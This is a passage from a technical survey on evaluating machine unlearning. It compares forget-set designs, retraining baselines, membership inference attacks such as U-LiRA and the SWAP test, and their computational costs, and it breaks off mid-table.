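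Reuse-N-N therefore looks like the best use of compute for ranking methods, although the evidence comes from one dataset and one architecture. Its confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the repeats all share the same trained models. An auditor who needs an accurate interval for a single method, not just a ranking, has more reason to use bootstrapping or Full, despite the extra compute.

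### When the audit costs more than retraining

Even the least compute-intensive of these schemes requires training hundreds of models to evaluate a method meant to avoid retraining one. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that running a separate evaluation for every deletion would defeat the purpose of approximate unlearning. They answer that a developer could evaluate a method once, then use it for later requests without repeating the evaluation.

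Suppose an auditor trains 100 original and 100 retrained models, and unlearning takes a fifth as much compute as retraining. With one unlearning run per original model, the audit uses as much compute as 220 training runs. Each later request saves 0.8 of a training run, so the savings match the compute used by the audit after 275 requests. A large company might receive that many in a week, but a hospital with one diagnostic model might never receive that many and would do better to retrain.

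The calculation also assumes that the method works as well on later requests as it did in the audit. Triantafillou and colleagues say this assumption needs strong evidence, but their own is mixed. They applied the methods to a dataset of handwritten characters, cut to the size of the face dataset, and allowed only light retuning. Only some leading entries still beat older methods, and they found no good settings for fanchuan's entry. The entry that resets 99% of the weights did best without any retuning. More extensive tuning could change these results, but it would also add computation to each new use.

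### Choosing the forget set

An audit for a particular deletion request should use the examples in that request. To test whether a method will handle future requests, an auditor needs several kinds of forget sets, because each kind can reveal a different failure.

| Forget set | Retrained model's behaviour | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About as accurate as on the test set | The method copes with a typical mix, most of it barely memorised | The method fails on ordinary data |
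| Class-wise | Never gives the missing label | The model has stopped using the label, perhaps without losing what it learned | The method does not even suppress the label, or it damages other classes |
| Highly memorised | Wrong on most examples | The method can undo learning that depended on these examples | Influence remains, or the method has overshot |
| Low-influence | Right on nearly all examples | The method does not over-forget, but doing nothing might also pass | The method marks the data by over-forgetting |

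Random forget sets have the advantage that the target accuracy is predictable. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that for a model retrained without a random forget set of n examples, the probability that forget and test accuracy differ by at least ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). With 5,000 examples, the probability of a gap of three points or more is below 0.03%. With 100 examples, the probability of a gap of ten points or more could be as high as 27% under this bound, so a small random set provides little information about accuracy.

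Class-wise sets are easy to define, but few privacy requests look like them. Lanyon and colleagues also use a more realistic version, in which they group the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones and remove one of the original classes. The broad label remains in use, so a method can't pass just by blocking it.

#### Memorisation and similarity

Zhao and colleagues found that, for most methods, unlearning gets harder as the forget set becomes more memorised. This is consistent with the original model's near-perfect score on the easy set. The exceptions were SalUn and random relabelling, which did better on highly memorised sets. Both methods push the model towards wrong labels, and a retrained model also gets most highly memorised examples wrong.

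Difficulty also rose with similarity between the forget and retain sets. Zhao and colleagues measured similarity by the features that the original network calculates just before its final layer. Their entanglement score is:

entanglement = (V_R + V_F) / (½ × (D_R + D_F))

V_R and V_F are the average squared distances of the retain and forget examples from the centre of their own set. D_R and D_F are the squared distances from those two centres to the centre of all the training data. The score is high when both sets are spread out and their centres nearly coincide. The CIFAR-10 forget sets had average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612, and every method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one. Performance dropped most for relabelling methods, probably because training the network to label one photograph of a horse as a truck also affects its output for similar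 horses in the retain set.

Both findings rely mainly on the tug-of-war score and share its weaknesses, though a version of the score that uses a membership test showed largely the same trends. How the two causes interact is less clear, because all the sets Zhao and colleagues built to vary memorisation were fairly entangled.

The best method also depended on the forget set. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning did best on moderately memorised images and SalUn on highly memorised ones. Real requests probably mix images from all levels of memorisation. When Zhao and colleagues combined 1,000 images from each level, the best of the four methods they applied to the whole set in a single pass scored 0.849. Splitting the set by memorisation and choosing a method for each part raised the score to 0.965.

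Calculating memorisation scores takes a lot of compute because it means training many models with and without particular examples. Zhao and colleagues found that a measure based on the model's confidence, which needs less compute, gave similar patterns of unlearning difficulty, so an auditor can build a hard test set without training all those models.

#### Low-influence and "worst-case" sets

Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, ask whether developers need to unlearn examples that hardly affected the model. They estimate each example's influence, drop the low-influence ones before unlearning, and report similar privacy and accuracy with up to about 50% less running time. A forget set full of low-influence examples is a weak test for an audit, like Zhao and colleagues' easy set.

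Low influence is also a risky reason to ignore someone's request. Kleiman and colleagues start from a definition of influence that compares models trained with and without one example. If a person has 20 near-identical photographs in the training data, removing one changes almost nothing because the other 19 remain, but removing all 20 could change a lot. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer measured the influence of all the person's data together.

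The "worst-case" set in *Challenging Forgets* has much in common with a low-influence set. Fan and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 for the images hardest to forget. Their algorithm alternates between unlearning the current selection and changing the selection to favour images the model still labels correctly after unlearning. The table compares this set with random ones, each a tenth of the training data. "Unseen" is the same kind of membership score as in the SalUn results, and the average gap includes it. CF-k fine-tunes only the network's last few layers.

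| Model | Random: forget accuracy (%) | Random: unseen (%) | Random: average gap | Worst-case: forget accuracy (%) | Worst-case: unseen (%) | Worst-case: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.72 | 12.86 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.92 | 10.96 | 2.00 | 100.00 | 0.02 | 1.37 |
| CF-k | 99.98 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 87.58 | 22.43 | 9.91 | 99.99 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
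| SalUn | 98.52 | 16.19 | 1.89 | 99.04 | 96.43 | 24.51 |

The retrained model labels every worst-case image correctly without having trained on any of them. The images are hard to forget in that sense, so a method that barely changes the original model can match retraining on them. CF-k leaves forget accuracy at 99.98% on the random set, so its gap of 0.08 on the worst-case set is poor evidence that it can remove anything. The worst-case set is still a good test for over-forgetting. SalUn had the smallest average gap of the nine methods on random sets, but after it was applied to the worst-case set, the membership test classified 96% of the forgotten images as unseen, compared with none for the retrained model. SCRUB moved from last place on random sets to second on the worst-case set.

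Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that unlearning results differed even between forget sets of the same size, so a pass on one set would have been a poor guide to the others. They tried gradient ascent, with and without further training on the retain set, on three sets of 100 CIFAR-10 images. On a set of highly influential images, every combination of settings either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. On random images, some runs brought the model closer to a retrained one but damaged it. On a third set, selected by a different pattern of influence, some runs made progress without breaking the model, using about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

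### Is retraining the right standard?

Critics point to cases where comparison with a retrained model answers the wrong question, or where the answer is incomplete.

A retrained model can still reveal the information that someone wanted removed if it also appears elsewhere in the training data. Yoon and colleagues argue that this is not a failure of unlearning, because the model learned the information from data it was allowed to use. They also distinguish unlearning from suppression, which would stop the model from revealing the information regardless of where it was learned. This is a convincing account of unlearning, but it won't reassure someone who wants their home address kept secret. The audit report should say that passing does not mean the information is gone.

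A retrained model can also be a poor reference when the developer has found only some of the harmful data. Suppose an attacker plants 500 images that make a classifier mislabel anything with a yellow sticker on it, and the developer finds 300. A model retrained without those 300 still trains on the other 200, so it may still mislabel anything with the sticker. If it does, an unlearned model that matches it will pass the audit while making the same error. Triantafillou and colleagues describe work on this problem that measures the unwanted behaviour directly, such as by counting how often a model confuses two classes whose labels someone had mixed up. That is the better test here, and it doesn't require a retrained model.

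Another weakness is that people who can query the model both before and after the deletion may be able to work out what was deleted. If the original model is 99% confident about a photograph and its replacement is only 30% confident, an observer can guess that the photograph was in the forget set. This would happen even with perfect retraining, and it is most likely for highly memorised examples, where the two models differ most. Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones cannot detect the problem, since both can have it, so an auditor who is worried about it has to test what an observer could infer from the models before and after deletion.

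Unlearning can also reduce privacy for people whose data is retained. Hayes and colleagues found that, with both SCRUB and the sparsity-based method, more than half of the retained examples leaked more about their membership after unlearning than before. An auditor can check for this by including retained examples in the comparison with the same reference models.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. Developers often train models in stages, with a different dataset for each, and the order of the stages affects the final weights. For simplified linear models, Yu and colleagues prove that if two models learn from the same datasets in different orders, gradient ascent on the forget set drives their predictions apart exponentially with the number of steps, so they can't both match a single retrained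 model.

They saw the same divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which they trained on four datasets in four different orders. Unlearning tended to be slowest when the forget set had come last. But the proof covers only gradient ascent in that linear setting, and the experiments leave out methods that also use the retain set, such as fine-tuning and SCRUB. The result is arguably more of a problem for methods that use only the forget set than for the retraining standard, because an auditor can make the target specific by retraining with the same stages in the same order, though this requires the developer to disclose the training history.

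None of these objections offers a better test of whether the forget set's influence is gone, but they show that an audit may need additional tests, depending on why someone asked for the deletion.

### When no retrained model exists

Sometimes retraining is too expensive, or the developer no longer has the data or the code. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute and stating what it does and does not approximate. Each of their suggestions has a cost:

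- If the forget set entered only in a late stage of training, the auditor can repeat that stage without it. This is close to full retraining, but it misses any copies of the data in earlier stages.
- A saved version of the model from before the forget set's first use has certainly not learned from it. But it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards from the retain set, so some of the difference has nothing to do with forgetting.
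- The auditor can run the whole comparison on a smaller model. This tests the unlearning method, not the model that people will use, and a smaller model may memorise different examples.

Test accuracy, the usual stand-in when the forget set is random, gives no target for individual examples. Without a reference, an auditor can still show that a model reveals data it was supposed to forget, for instance if it reproduces word for word a private record that appears nowhere else. A good result is much harder to interpret, because the auditor doesn't know how a model that never trained on the data would behave. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a developer who has neither a retrained model nor a justified substitute should claim only that the model no longer discloses the data under the tests used. This problem arises most often with large language models, which need their own substitutes.

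## Testing each forgotten example for traces of membership

An auditor can compare how the unlearned model behaves on each forgotten example with how models retrained without the forget set behave on it. In membership inference, a tester uses this comparison to guess whether the model ever trained on the example. If the tester guesses correctly more often than chance, the unlearned model still contains a trace of the data.

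### The membership game

Hayes and colleagues set up the game between a challenger and a tester:

1. The challenger trains a model, chooses a forget set from its training data and applies an unlearning method.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, they draw an example from the forget set. On tails, they draw an example that the model never trained on.
3. The tester receives the example and the unlearned model, and answers "forgotten" or "unseen".

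The tester knows the training algorithm, the unlearning method and what kind of data the challenger uses. If unlearned models are indistinguishable from retrained ones, no strategy wins more than half the time on average. This assumes that forgotten and unseen examples come from the same source. If the challenger removed every airplane image and drew unseen examples from all ten classes, the tester could do well from the images alone.

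Ordinary membership inference tests whether a model was trained on an example, usually by checking for high confidence. Over-forgetting can instead leave the model with unusually low confidence. An ordinary test would then classify an over-forgotten photograph as unseen, and the auditor would record the unlearning as a success. A tester who knows how the unlearning method behaves would recognise the low confidence as a sign that the model had been made to forget the photograph.

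### Why one rule for every example is weak

Most unlearning papers use a *population attack*, which applies the same decision rule to every example. Versions of this attack differ in how they learn the rule.

Kurmanji and colleagues train a small classifier to distinguish forgotten examples from unseen test examples by the unlearned model's loss (its error on each example). They train it on half of the forget set and half of an equal-sized set of test examples, then score it on the other halves. They describe this test as far from the best that privacy researchers have. Jia and colleagues instead train their classifier on retain and test examples, then count how many forgotten examples it labels as unseen. The membership scores in the SalUn results are computed this way. Because the classifier isn't trained on any forgotten examples, this test can count over-forgetting as success.

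Other papers use *shadow models*, which the tester trains to learn how outputs look when an example was or wasn't in the training data. But if the tester pools the outputs for all examples to learn one rule, the test is still a population attack.

Using one confidence threshold for every example is a weak test because some examples are much easier than others. Suppose a clear photograph gets 99% confidence from models that never trained on it and 99.9% from models that trained on it and then unlearned it. For a blurry photograph, the figures are 30% and 70%. A threshold of 50% works for the blurry photograph but classifies the clear one as unlearned in both cases. A threshold of 99.5% works for the clear photograph but classifies the blurry one as never trained on in both cases. No single threshold gets more than three of the four cases right, while a separate threshold for each photograph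 gets all four.

A *per-example attack* uses this advantage by giving each example its own decision rule. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), calibrating the threshold to each example greatly improves ordinary membership inference.

### U-LiRA step by step

U-LiRA is the per-example attack that Hayes and colleagues built for unlearning. It adapts LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022 for ordinary membership inference. Kurmanji and colleagues had made an earlier adaptation. For each example, the tester does the following:

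1. Draw a training set that includes the example, and train a shadow model on it.
2. Apply the unlearning method to that model, with the example in the forget set.
3. Train another model from scratch without the forget set.
4. Record the probability p that each of the last two models gives the correct label, and convert it to a logit-scaled confidence, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Repeat with new training sets, then fit one normal curve to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the retrained models.
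6. Calculate the same value for the model under audit, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

The scaling spreads out probabilities that bunch up near 100%. A probability of 99% becomes 4.6, and 99.9% becomes 6.9. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) explains that the scaled values also come closer to a normal distribution. The tester can therefore describe each curve with only a mean and a standard deviation, which takes fewer models than estimating its whole shape.

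If "forgotten" and "unseen" are equally likely beforehand, the membership probability is:

membership probability = height of forgotten curve / (height of forgotten curve + height of unseen curve)

Suppose the forgotten values follow N(2.0, 0.5²), the unseen values follow N(1.0, 0.5²), and the audited model gives 1.9. This is 0.2 standard deviations from the centre of the forgotten curve and 1.8 from the centre of the unseen curve. Both curves have the same width, so their common factor cancels:

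e^(−0.2²/2) / (e^(−0.2²/2) + e^(−1.8²/2)) = 0.980 / (0.980 + 0.198) ≈ 0.83

The tester should therefore answer "forgotten", with a probability of about 83%.

Forget accuracy would reveal almost none of this. Converted back to probabilities, the centres of the curves are 88% and 73%, and the audited model's output is 87%, so all three predictions are confident and correct. Even models that never trained on the example give the correct label a probability below 50% only about one time in 44, so accuracy on this example can differ between the two groups by little more than two percentage points. But a tester who answers "forgotten" whenever the unconverted value is above 1.5 will be right 84% of the time.

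If the tester guesses correctly clearly more than half the time over many models, unlearning has failed for that example. The model is still too confident if the forgotten curve lies to the right of the unseen one, and it has over-forgotten the example if the curve lies to the left. If the tester is right about half the time, U-LiRA has found no trace of the example, but a better test might still find one.

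### How much the simple attack missed

Hayes and colleagues showed that population attacks had made unlearning look safer than it was. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. They ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per model, for a total of 10,240 runs per method. Each forget set had 200 random images from a single class, a setup that earlier work had found especially hard to defend against attacks.

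U-LiRA needs this many runs because every image has to appear in every role. Each image is in a model's training half about half the time. A forget set contains 200 of the roughly 2,500 training images of that class, so each run has about a 4% chance of forgetting a given image. Hayes and colleagues used half of the runs as shadow models, which gives about 205 that forgot each image. After they discarded runs in which unlearning had failed by its own criteria, at least 128 remained for each curve.

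They compared U-LiRA with Kurmanji and colleagues' simple attack, the strongest of the population attacks they tried. Without unlearning, both attacks were right more than 85% of the time. Against SCRUB and the sparsity-based method, which resisted the attacks best, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 60%, while U-LiRA's stayed above 70%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the simple attack. The simple attack did worse even though it was trained on labelled outputs of the model under attack, which U-LiRA did not use.

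Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. A developer can therefore use a population attack to discard weak methods early, but should not use its score to measure how much privacy the best method provides.

#### Examples that became more exposed

The averages hide large differences between images. For every image in the class, Hayes and colleagues averaged the membership probability over 100 models that had unlearned it and compared this with the average before unlearning. The probability fell for a large share of images under most methods. However, every method also made some images easier to identify as training data than before, so someone who asked for one of those images to be removed would have less privacy than if they had not asked.

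The result for a single image also depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues tested one image on 100 models trained to forget it, which differed only in the random order of the training and unlearning batches. The average membership probability was above 90%, but on 20 of the models it was below 60%, and on ten U-LiRA wrongly answered "unseen". An auditor who tested only one of those ten models would have reported that the image was safe. An auditor judging one deployed model has only that model's outputs, so a low membership probability for any single person is weak evidence of forgetting.

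#### Fine-tuned language models

Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a large language model from Google. Training it from scratch hundreds of times was impractical, so they studied only data it had learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer examples and 300 handmade ones. The handmade examples were 100 random strings, 100 questions whose answers revealed made-up private details, such as a named person's salary, and 100 questions with false or adversarial answers. The model had memorised all 300 before the researchers unlearned them one group at a time.

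The experiments used gradient ascent on the forget set and further training on the retained data, each for ten passes. In the further-training runs, U-LiRA's accuracy never dropped below 80% for the private details or the false answers. The simple attack was much less successful and could again have led an evaluator to conclude that unlearning had worked. Each U-LiRA curve came from only ten shadow models, so the exact percentages are less certain than in the image experiments, but the gap between the attacks was large.

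### Why stopping too late exposes examples again

The random strings behaved differently. After two passes of further training on the retained data, the forgotten and unseen curves largely overlapped, and U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply. From the third pass accuracy rose again, and by the tenth it had returned to its level before unlearning, because the forgotten curve had moved past the unseen one. The model now assigned the strings much lower probability than a model that had never trained on them would, and this difference made them easy to identify again.

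It is hard to choose one stopping point for a whole forget set because some examples need more unlearning than others. Suppose an ordinary photograph and an easy one both start with an average logit-scaled confidence of 3.0, and each unlearning pass lowers it by one point. All the confidence distributions have a standard deviation of 0.5. Models that never trained on the photographs average 1.0 on the ordinary one and 2.0 on the easy one, so matching those averages takes two passes for the ordinary photograph but only one for the easy one.

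| Passes | Forgotten average | Correct guesses, ordinary photograph (%) | Correct guesses, easy photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 98 | 84 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 84 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 50 | 84 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 84 | 98 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 98 | over 99 |

Stopping unlearning after one pass protects the easy photograph but exposes the ordinary one, and stopping after two passes does the opposite. If unlearning stops halfway between those points, the tester is right 69% of the time on both photographs. SCRUB's privacy variant has this problem because it chooses the saved model by average error.

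Tsiolakis and colleagues recommend running a membership test after every pass to decide when to stop. They used a population attack, which can find the best compromise for the whole set but can't show which examples have already been unlearned too much.

Hayes and colleagues tried a version of per-example stopping on the random strings. They left a string out of further unlearning steps once its probability fell to the average for models never trained on it, and ended unlearning when more than half of the strings had reached that point. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. The probabilities of many strings kept falling after those strings were left out, probably because the model was learning to assign a low probability to any random string.

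Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, argue that treating all forgotten examples alike inevitably leaves some under-forgotten and others over-forgotten. Their mathematical argument relies on rough approximations, but their experiments are informative. Their method, GSUO, sets different kinds of targets for images the original model classifies confidently and images near the boundary between two classes. On CIFAR-10, GSUO's forget accuracy was 82.25%, close to both the retrained model's 81.24% and GSUO's own test accuracy of 82.08%. Yet U-LiRA ranked a random forgotten image as more likely to be a member than a random unseen one 74.9% of the time. No other approximate method they tested did better.

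### Harm to the retained data

Of the methods Hayes and colleagues tested, NegGrad+ harmed the privacy of retained images the most. It increased the membership probability for nearly 70% of those images. The method runs gradient ascent on the forget set while continuing normal training on the retain set.

The likely cause is that many methods overfit to the retain set when they train further on it to repair the damage from unlearning. Hayes and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any single example. They tried a three-way version of the game, in which the tester must say whether an example was retained, forgotten or unseen. The tester could easily pick out retained images, and most mistakes were between forgotten and unseen ones.

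Several later studies found the same kind of harm but disagree on its size. Tsiolakis and colleagues found that SFTC, a method that fine-tunes on the retain set while deliberately confusing the model about the forget set, strengthened the membership signal of retained data. SCRUB had little side effect in their tests. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that LiRA and two other existing attacks did only slightly better on retained data after unlearning than before.

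Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*. They ran a population attack on ResNet-18 models and measured the share of retained examples it correctly identified as training data. That share rose after all five unlearning methods they tested, including from 80.6% to 87.7% for SCRUB on CIFAR-10. It also rose after retraining, from about 80% to over 90%.

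The result for retraining is surprising because leaving out some of the data should not by itself make the rest so much easier to identify. Part of the explanation may be that the measure counts the retained examples that the attack correctly identifies but not the unseen examples that it wrongly flags. An attack that labels more examples as members will therefore score higher, even if it is no better at telling the two groups apart. An auditor should count both missed members and unseen examples wrongly flagged as members. Any increase that also occurs in retrained models comes from removing the data or from training differences, not from the unlearning method.

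### What later work confirmed and changed

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) confirms that population attacks underestimate the risk and finds that accuracy gaps can hide it. With a mix of easily identified and well-protected images in the forget set, SCRUB and a version of gradient ascent had almost the same accuracy gap, 7.5 and 7.75 points. The paper's attack, set to wrongly flag only 1% of unseen images, detected 8.5% of the easily identified images after unlearning with SCRUB, but 22.8% after unlearning with gradient ascent.

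Naderloui and colleagues got much weaker results with U-LiRA than Hayes and colleagues did. Their rebuilt version of the attack, tested on random images from one class, was right 53.8% of the time against SCRUB and 50.2% against the sparsity-based method. Differences in training probably explain much of this gap. Hayes and colleagues' models had an average test accuracy of 73%, partly because they were trained on half the data without the usual random changes to images, such as flips and crops. Naderloui and colleagues' shadow models reached at least 88%, and models that overfit less tend to leak less about their training data. The 70% figure is therefore not a general estimate of how much SCRUB leaks.

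The attack's accuracy also depends on which images are tested. Naderloui and colleagues first ran ordinary LiRA to find the images most exposed before unlearning, then put them in the forget set alongside well-protected ones. On the exposed images alone, the same U-LiRA attack was right 62.8% of the time against SCRUB. A random sample would contain few such images, so an auditor who wants to measure the risk to the most exposed people has to look for their images deliberately.

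#### Two questions that need different comparisons

Naderloui and colleagues also question where the unseen curve should come from. U-LiRA's published algorithm takes it from retrained models. But unlearning can change a model's outputs on any image, including those it never trained on. A tester who compares an unlearned model with retrained ones may detect that general change and mistake it for a trace of one person's photograph.

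They therefore run two tests. The privacy test takes the unseen curve from models that never trained on the image but have unlearned other data. The efficacy test takes that curve from retrained models, and the tester must distinguish an unlearned model's output on a forgotten image from a retrained model's output on an unseen one.

| Method | Privacy test, correct guesses (%) | Efficacy test, correct guesses (%) |
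|---|---|---|
| Sparsity-based | 54.4 | 81.1 |
| SCRUB | 65.5 | 67.4 |

The sparsity-based method does well at hiding who asked for deletion from an outsider who has access only to the unlearned model, but the model it produces is easy to tell apart from a retrained one. The privacy test alone would have passed this model, so an audit that claims equivalence to retraining needs the efficacy test.

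The criticism applies more to U-LiRA's written algorithm than to the CIFAR-10 results. For those results, Hayes and colleagues took their unseen curves from models that had unlearned other images, so they in effect ran a privacy test.

Later researchers have also reduced the computation. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) uses an efficient version of U-LiRA that trains 50 original models and unlearns 40 random forget sets from each. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 target images with U-LiRA, using 30 unlearned shadow models for each image, takes about 270 times as much computation as training one shadow model. They estimate that their own attack takes about 36 times as much, because it reuses each shadow model for many images in different roles.

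### Is the attacker too well informed?

Few real attackers meet U-LiRA's assumptions, which are that the attacker knows the training algorithm and the unlearning method, has plenty of similar data, and can train hundreds of models.

Jebreel and Sánchez criticize LiRA more broadly, based on ordinary membership inference. They argue that earlier tests exaggerated its power by attacking overconfident models, setting thresholds with labelled data from the target model, and assuming that half of all candidates were in the training data. When they used standard methods to reduce overfitting, the attack became much weaker. The examples it flagged as most vulnerable also changed a lot between runs.

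The membership probability depends heavily on how common forgotten examples are among the candidates. In the worked example, a fair coin decided whether each candidate was a forgotten example, so a value of 1.9 gave a probability of 83%. If only one candidate in ten were a forgotten example, the same value would give about 35%, and an attacker who concluded that the candidate was in the data would probably be wrong.

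Hayes and colleagues accept that the attack may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that privacy is generally a worst-case property, so an evaluation should come as close as it can to the best possible attacker. An attack may fail because it was weak, and a better one may appear after the model's release. The fair coin is also appropriate because an audit is meant to measure whether two groups of outputs differ, rather than to decide whether a particular stranger was in the data.

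This is a good answer to the complaint about the attacker's knowledge, because an auditor working with the developer has the training recipe and the data and can use both. The complaint about overconfident models still stands, since a result from badly overfitted models is weak evidence about a well-trained one, however strong the attacker. The auditor's shadow models should therefore follow the same recipe as the model under audit.

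Even U-LiRA can be weaker than the strongest possible attack, because it assumes that the values follow normal distributions. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which the forgotten values formed two humps but had almost the same mean and spread as the unseen values. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a version that estimated the actual shape of each distribution was right nearly 80% of the time. On a real CIFAR-10 image with skewed values, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. An auditor should therefore plot the shadow values before accepting a result close to 50%.

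## Checking that the membership test can be trusted

If a membership test reliably picks out the examples a model was meant to forget, unlearning has failed. If it can't, either their influence is gone or the test is too weak to detect it, and we can't tell which from the score. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, call it "illusory forgetting" when a model seems to have forgotten only because the test failed.

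An auditor can never completely rule out that the membership test is wrong, but can check it on two models for which the right answer is known. The original model was trained on the forget set and the retrained model was not, so a good test should detect the forget set only in the original.

### Can the test find the data before unlearning?

The score on the original model shows how much a test can detect. In the experiments by Mirlach and colleagues with Tiny-ImageNet, the original and retrained models scored 88% and 50%, a gap wide enough to tell good unlearning from bad. When they removed half of CIFAR-10, the scores were 56.42% and 50.24%. Fine-tuning scored 52.40%, which leaves about a third of the gap between the original and retrained models, even though it is close to guessing.

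A test that works on one kind of model can also fail on another. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared many tests under different training conditions. A simple test that sets a confidence threshold for each class was right 82% of the time on a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, but only 58% of the time on the same kind of network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. A quantile test, which predicts a threshold for each image, dropped much less, from 81% to 73%. An auditor therefore has to try the test on the actual original model and cannot rely on a published benchmark.

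A test may score near 50% on the original model because the test is weak or because the model memorised little, since Chen and colleagues found that tests generally do better the more a model overfits. In either case, the test cannot show that unlearning removed anything, and the auditor needs a stronger test or a forget set that the model memorised more.

### Does a retrained model get a perfect score?

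Many tests wrongly identify forget-set examples as training data in a model that never trained on them. In the SalUn results, for example, the test classified only 12.88% of the forget set as unseen by the retrained model, which had seen none of it. One possible cause is that the forgotten photographs happen to be easier than the unseen ones they are compared with, so any model is more confident about them.

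*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) removes this kind of error with a version of the membership game modelled on cryptographic games. The challenger randomly splits the data into a retain set and equally sized forget and test sets. A coin flip decides whether the adversary (the tester) receives examples only from the forget set or only from the test set, and the adversary guesses which.

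For a single split, let A be the difference between two probabilities:

A = P(adversary answers "forgotten", given forget examples) − P(adversary answers "forgotten", given test examples)

The adversary's *advantage* is the absolute value of the average of A over all possible splits. It is 0 if the adversary does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right. Tu and colleagues define unlearning quality as 1 minus the advantage of the best adversary.

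Retraining provably has a quality of exactly 1. Swapping the forget and test sets of any split leaves the retain set unchanged, so retraining produces the same distribution of models, and the adversary responds to each example as before. But the examples it tends to call "forgotten" are now in the opposite set, so A keeps its size but changes sign. Every split has a partner like this, so A averages zero across all splits, however biased the adversary is.

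Nobody can try every split, so the *SWAP test* uses one split and its partner. The auditor trains one model on the retain set plus group 1 and unlearns group 1, then trains another on the retain set plus group 2 and unlearns group 2:

SWAP advantage = |A₁ + A₂| / 2

Retraining still gets zero when the splits are swapped. Two unrelated random splits would not guarantee this, because some examples could be in the forget set both times, and an adversary could memorise a list of them and answer correctly without querying the model. Swapping prevents this because a list that is right for one split is wrong for the other.

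#### Why subtracting the retrained model's score fails

A simpler correction would be to subtract the test's accuracy on the retrained model from its accuracy on the unlearned one. Tu and colleagues use six data points to show the problem with this. Suppose a test on a retrained model gives photographs 1 to 3 membership scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and photographs 4 to 6 scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. It labels a photograph "forgotten" if the score is at least 0.5. Method X leaves a trace that raises the score of every forgotten photograph by 0.1. Method Y is worse, raising it by 0.2.

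| Model | Test accuracy, 1–3 forgotten | Test accuracy, 4–6 forgotten | A, 1–3 forgotten | A, 4–6 forgotten | SWAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 2/6 | 4/6 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Method X | 3/6 | 4/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Method Y | 4/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If photographs 4 to 6 are the forget set, the test is right four times out of six on all three models. Subtracting the retrained model's accuracy gives zero, so both methods look perfect. The remaining traces don't change the test's answers because photographs 5 and 6 were already above the threshold and photograph 4 is too far below it. If photographs 1 to 3 are the forget set, the same subtraction gives 1/6 for X and 2/6 for Y. The subtraction therefore depends on which photographs were forgotten, whereas the SWAP advantage uses both groups and ranks the methods correctly.

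Uncorrected accuracy is also misleading. With photographs 1 to 3 forgotten, the test is right exactly half the time on method X, which looks like perfect unlearning, but only a third of the time on the retrained model.

#### What the SWAP test cannot fix

The swap guarantees that a retrained model passes the test, but a model that has unlearned badly may pass too. Tu and colleagues used four existing attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Retraining received a quality score of 0.993, as it should. The original model, which had unlearned nothing, scored 0.587, although a perfect attack would have given it 0. They attribute this partly to weak attacks. When they trained the original model with added noise (differential privacy), it scored as high as 0.972 without any unlearning. A quality score therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the original model's score.

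The threshold can also hide a leak. The best approximate method in these experiments was SSD, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the forget set. It had a quality of 0.888, and Tu and colleagues take this as support for their measure because SSD was the newest method. But they also report that the attack's AUC (how often it ranks a forgotten image above an unseen one) was about 76% for SSD, compared with 62% for the original model and 51% for the retrained one. Unlike the advantage, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. One explanation is that the attack ranked the images well but its threshold was badly set. An auditor should try several thresholds before accepting a low advantage.

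The SWAP test requires at least two trained models, and Tu and colleagues averaged over three models for each split. To save compute, they suggest testing on a smaller dataset. With a tenth of the data, the methods ranked in almost the same order, but their scores changed a lot. For example, fine-tuning only the final layer scored 0.131 on the small dataset and 0.634 on the full one.

The proof also assumes random splits, so it doesn't cover class-wise forgetting or requests from people with unusual photographs. Because the second model has to train on the test examples, the SWAP test evaluates an unlearning method, not the particular model a company has deployed.

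### Does the verdict depend on the attack?

Chen and colleagues describe two ways to use membership tests in an unlearning audit. A *fixed-data audit* keeps the forget set the same and changes the model. The test should classify the forget set as training data for the original model and as unseen for the retrained one. These are some of their results for a random tenth of CIFAR-100:

| Test | Original model, correct (%) | Retrained model, correct (%) |
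|---|---|---|
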